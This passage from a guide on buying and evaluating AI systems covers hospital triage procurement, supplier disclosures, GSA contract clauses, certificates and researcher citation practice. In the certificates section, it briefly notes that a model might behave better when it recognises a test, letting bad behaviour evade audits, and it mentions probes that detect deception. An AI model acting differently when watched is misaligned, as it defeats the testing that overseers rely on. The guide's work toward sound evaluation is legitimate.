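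The hospital therefore buys the assistant as a second reader that can raise a patient's priority but never lower it. Nurses must enter their own rating before they see the assistant's. In the silent trial, nurses couldn't defer to the assistant, so the 2% figure would no longer apply if they started to.

### What to request in confidence

A confidentiality agreement lets the hospital ask for material that the supplier won't publish. It should make four requests.

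1. *The full audit report, with its scope and exclusions.* Desai argues that executives choosing a supplier need to know who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, and which safeguards they examined or left out. The hospital may not get the whole report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full versions to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, with summaries or redacted copies for everyone else. In that case, the hospital should ask for the pages on scope and a statement from the auditor on whether the missing text affects the conclusions.
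2. *Results for the exact version supplied.* These should come from tests with the safeguards, tools and instructions that the hospital will use. Scores for the developer's own chatbot aren't a substitute.
3. *Known failures.* The hospital should ask for a list of unresolved faults that could affect triage, with the date the supplier found each one. An empty list is a bad sign, because it probably means that nobody looked.
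4. *Incident history.* For each incident, the hospital needs to know what happened, how long the supplier took to notice and what it changed. California won't publish individual incident reports, so the supplier may be the only source.

A refusal is weak evidence of bad results, because a supplier may not want to spend a lawyer's time on a small customer. The reason it gives and its response to a smaller request are more informative.

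| Supplier's reply | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains security details | Probably true of some pages | Ask for the scope, exclusions and conclusions |
| It resells the model and has no such documents | Often true | Ask it to forward the request, or buy from the developer |
| It keeps no record of failures or incidents | A serious gap in practice | Record "not done" and reconsider the purchase |
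| It never shares this with customers | Could be policy, cost or embarrassment | Offer to read the document on the supplier's premises, or to accept yes-or-no answers |

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Developers therefore have good reason to limit access to confidential information, but confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse all access.

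If the supplier refuses to disclose something, the hospital should ask whether its own tests could fill the gap. They can replace missing results for the exact version, but they can't reveal incidents at other hospitals. If the supplier won't disclose those incidents, the hospital should give the assistant a smaller role or choose another supplier.

### Contract terms that keep the assessment valid

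The hospital's trial results apply only to the version it tested, so the contract needs to cover changes to the model. Private buyers can borrow from a clause by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for US federal agencies. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and counts as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A private buyer should insist on the same, since a supplier could otherwise undo a negotiated right by editing the terms on its website.

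The middle column below draws on these two accounts and on Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

| Term | GSA's clause | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Within seven days, if a material change worsens accuracy or bias, or weakens safeguards | Also 30 days' warning of planned changes |
| Time to test a replacement | Reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | A firm right, lasting as long as the hospital's trial |
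| Right to test | The government can run automated tests on the system its users have | The same, throughout the contract |
| Notice of problems | Within 72 hours, for a material violation of the clause | The same for any incident that endangered a patient, including at other customers |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time | The same, with a refund for the unused period |

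The 30 days' warning comes from an earlier version of the clause, a June draft described in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). That draft required the warning for planned material changes. It also required suppliers to report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours and then provide daily updates.

Advance warning is important because, as Zava notes, the seven days start only when the supplier identifies the change. The hospital could be using a worse model on patients for weeks before the supplier notices. It can protect itself by running the same few hundred past cases every week and investigating any change in the ratings.

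Buying through another company leaves less time to prepare for a model's retirement. When a third party controls the retirement, GSA's clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on the notice. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. A hospital that heard a week after the announcement would have had 54 days, two fewer than its eight-week trial needs, and it would also have needed time to analyse the results. The hospital should therefore have a plan for working without the assistant. It should also check when its testing software will be retired, since OpenAI scheduled its Evals tools to shut down on November 30 too.

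Outside audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to come with the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The contract can list the events that require a new audit: a different underlying model, a new connection to patient records, weaker safeguards or a serious incident. The assistant should go back to silent mode until the supplier provides the new audit.

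For AI agents, GSA's clause also requires a summary of the intermediate steps the system records, such as the sources it retrieved. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A hospital can use the summary to reconstruct what the assistant did, but not to establish why the assistant did it.

### What governments ask suppliers to document

In the United States, the main documentation rule is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Federal agencies seeking to buy a language model must request its acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report bad outputs. The rule also covers models inside other software, but not national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB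 extends it.

If the planned use requires it, an agency can ask for more information, such as the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests, the system's standing instructions, and any changes a reseller made to the model's output. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It also says they can generally get more information from suppliers closer to the original developer.

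The memo is meant to keep models truthful and politically neutral, so it doesn't require an outside audit, an incident history or tests for a particular job such as triage. An agency may use the documents for broader comparisons of bids, but only if its solicitation includes suitable criteria.

The legal-affairs site Lawfare criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The first criticism is fair, because the test results that agencies can request are the supplier's own. The second is overstated, because the memo tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to do so before extending them.

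The British government asks for less. *PPN 017* (2025), a policy note for central government bodies, offers sample questions about whether a supplier used AI to write its bid and whether AI forms part of the service. These questions are optional, and buyers shouldn't score the answers. The note includes no request for model cards or test reports, but buyers can add and score relevant questions of their own.

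Under *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), British central government bodies should consult the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology early about certain AI purchases worth £5 million or more, including AI in essential health services and AI that processes health records. The £5 million includes expected usage fees over the life of the contract, so a triage assistant with a low price per patient could still qualify. The guidance is about national security and supply, so a hospital that follows it will still have to write its own questions about the model.

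### What certificates cover

Suppliers often respond to requests for evidence with a certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* distinguishes three common ones.

| Certificate | What it covers | What the hospital still needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The supplier's general controls over its service, such as who can reach customers' data | How the model behaves |
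| ISO 42001 | How the organisation manages its AI | How the particular assistant behaves |
| AIUC-1 | Tests of an AI agent, and the controls around it | Whether the certified agent matches the one on offer, and how well it does triage |

SOC 2 is useful to the hospital because a supplier with poor security could leak patient records even if its model is good. A Type 2 report is better than a Type 1 because the auditor checks that the controls worked over a period, not just that they were well designed on one date. KPMG expects a coming revision of the SOC 2 criteria to address technologies such as AI.

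AIUC-1 certification is closer to what the hospital wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. AIUC retests agents every quarter, and outside firms audit the supplier's controls every year. KPMG, which has a certified AI system of its own, lists the legal assistant Harvey and the coding tool Cursor among the other holders.

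The scheme has serious conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The founders reply that they would lose money by insuring bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to test carefully, but it doesn't make the testing independent. Suppliers also choose their auditor and decide which agent to certify. Desai calls a new joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 promising, but Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC, which could gain from their paper's proposal that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence.

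Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the certificate covers, and requesting the latest quarterly results. Buyers should also look closely at the safety and society sections, because a supplier can meet some of their requirements with documents alone.

Neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 certifies a developer's claims about what happens inside its model. Checking a claim that a probe detects deception, for example, would require running the probe on the model's activations and measuring how often it is wrong. A SOC 2 auditor instead examines the company's controls, and AIUC-1's testers attack an agent and observe its behaviour. Many certified agents also run on another company's model, so their makers may have no access to its activations. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, AIUC-1's tests could miss bad behaviour, just as the developer's own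 tests could.

### Advice for researchers

Researchers can cite any disclosure to show what a developer reported, but they need more support before citing it as evidence that the report is true.

| Disclosure | What a researcher can cite it for | What needs replication or further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's account of its own tests | What the developer says it did and found | That the finding holds under other prompts and settings |
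| An admission of error | That the error happened, since the developer had little reason to invent it | How common such errors are |
| An outside evaluation with special access | What the evaluator found in that version | That later versions behave the same way |
| Interpretability research on a closed model | The developer's finding and method | That the method works elsewhere, by trying it on an open model |
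| An index score | How the developer did on that index's questions | Any claim about safety |

Reproducing a result on an open model would support the method but would not confirm the original finding. If Anthropic reports a feature for guilt in Claude and a student finds a similar one in Gemma, the student has learned that the method can find such features, but not whether Anthropic labelled Claude's feature correctly.

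A paper should give enough detail for readers to tell whether they could repeat the work. Here is an invented record for a study of Fable 5.2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and seller | claude-fable-5-2, through Amazon's cloud |
| Dates of testing | December 1 to 4, 2026 |
| Access | Ordinary paid account with standard safeguards; replies only |
| Settings | No system prompt, no tools, default temperature; 200 prompts, five runs each |
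| Developer's role | No free credits and no review before publication |
| Documents cited | Anthropic's system card, from a copy saved on December 5, 2026 |

The dates are necessary because the identifier claude-fable-5-2 doesn't contain one, so readers can't tell from the name whether Anthropic has since changed the model. If a researcher had special access, the paper should describe the terms of that access, including any right the developer had to delay or edit the results. "API access" is too vague, because one account may have filters that another doesn't.

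Researchers should also plan for the model to be retired. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for about 14 months after the date in its identifier. A doctoral student who built a two-year project on it would have lost access before finishing, and might have been unable to run an extra experiment that reviewers requested. The safest plan is to save every transcript and also run the main experiment on a downloadable model, so that others can repeat at least that experiment after the commercial model is retired.
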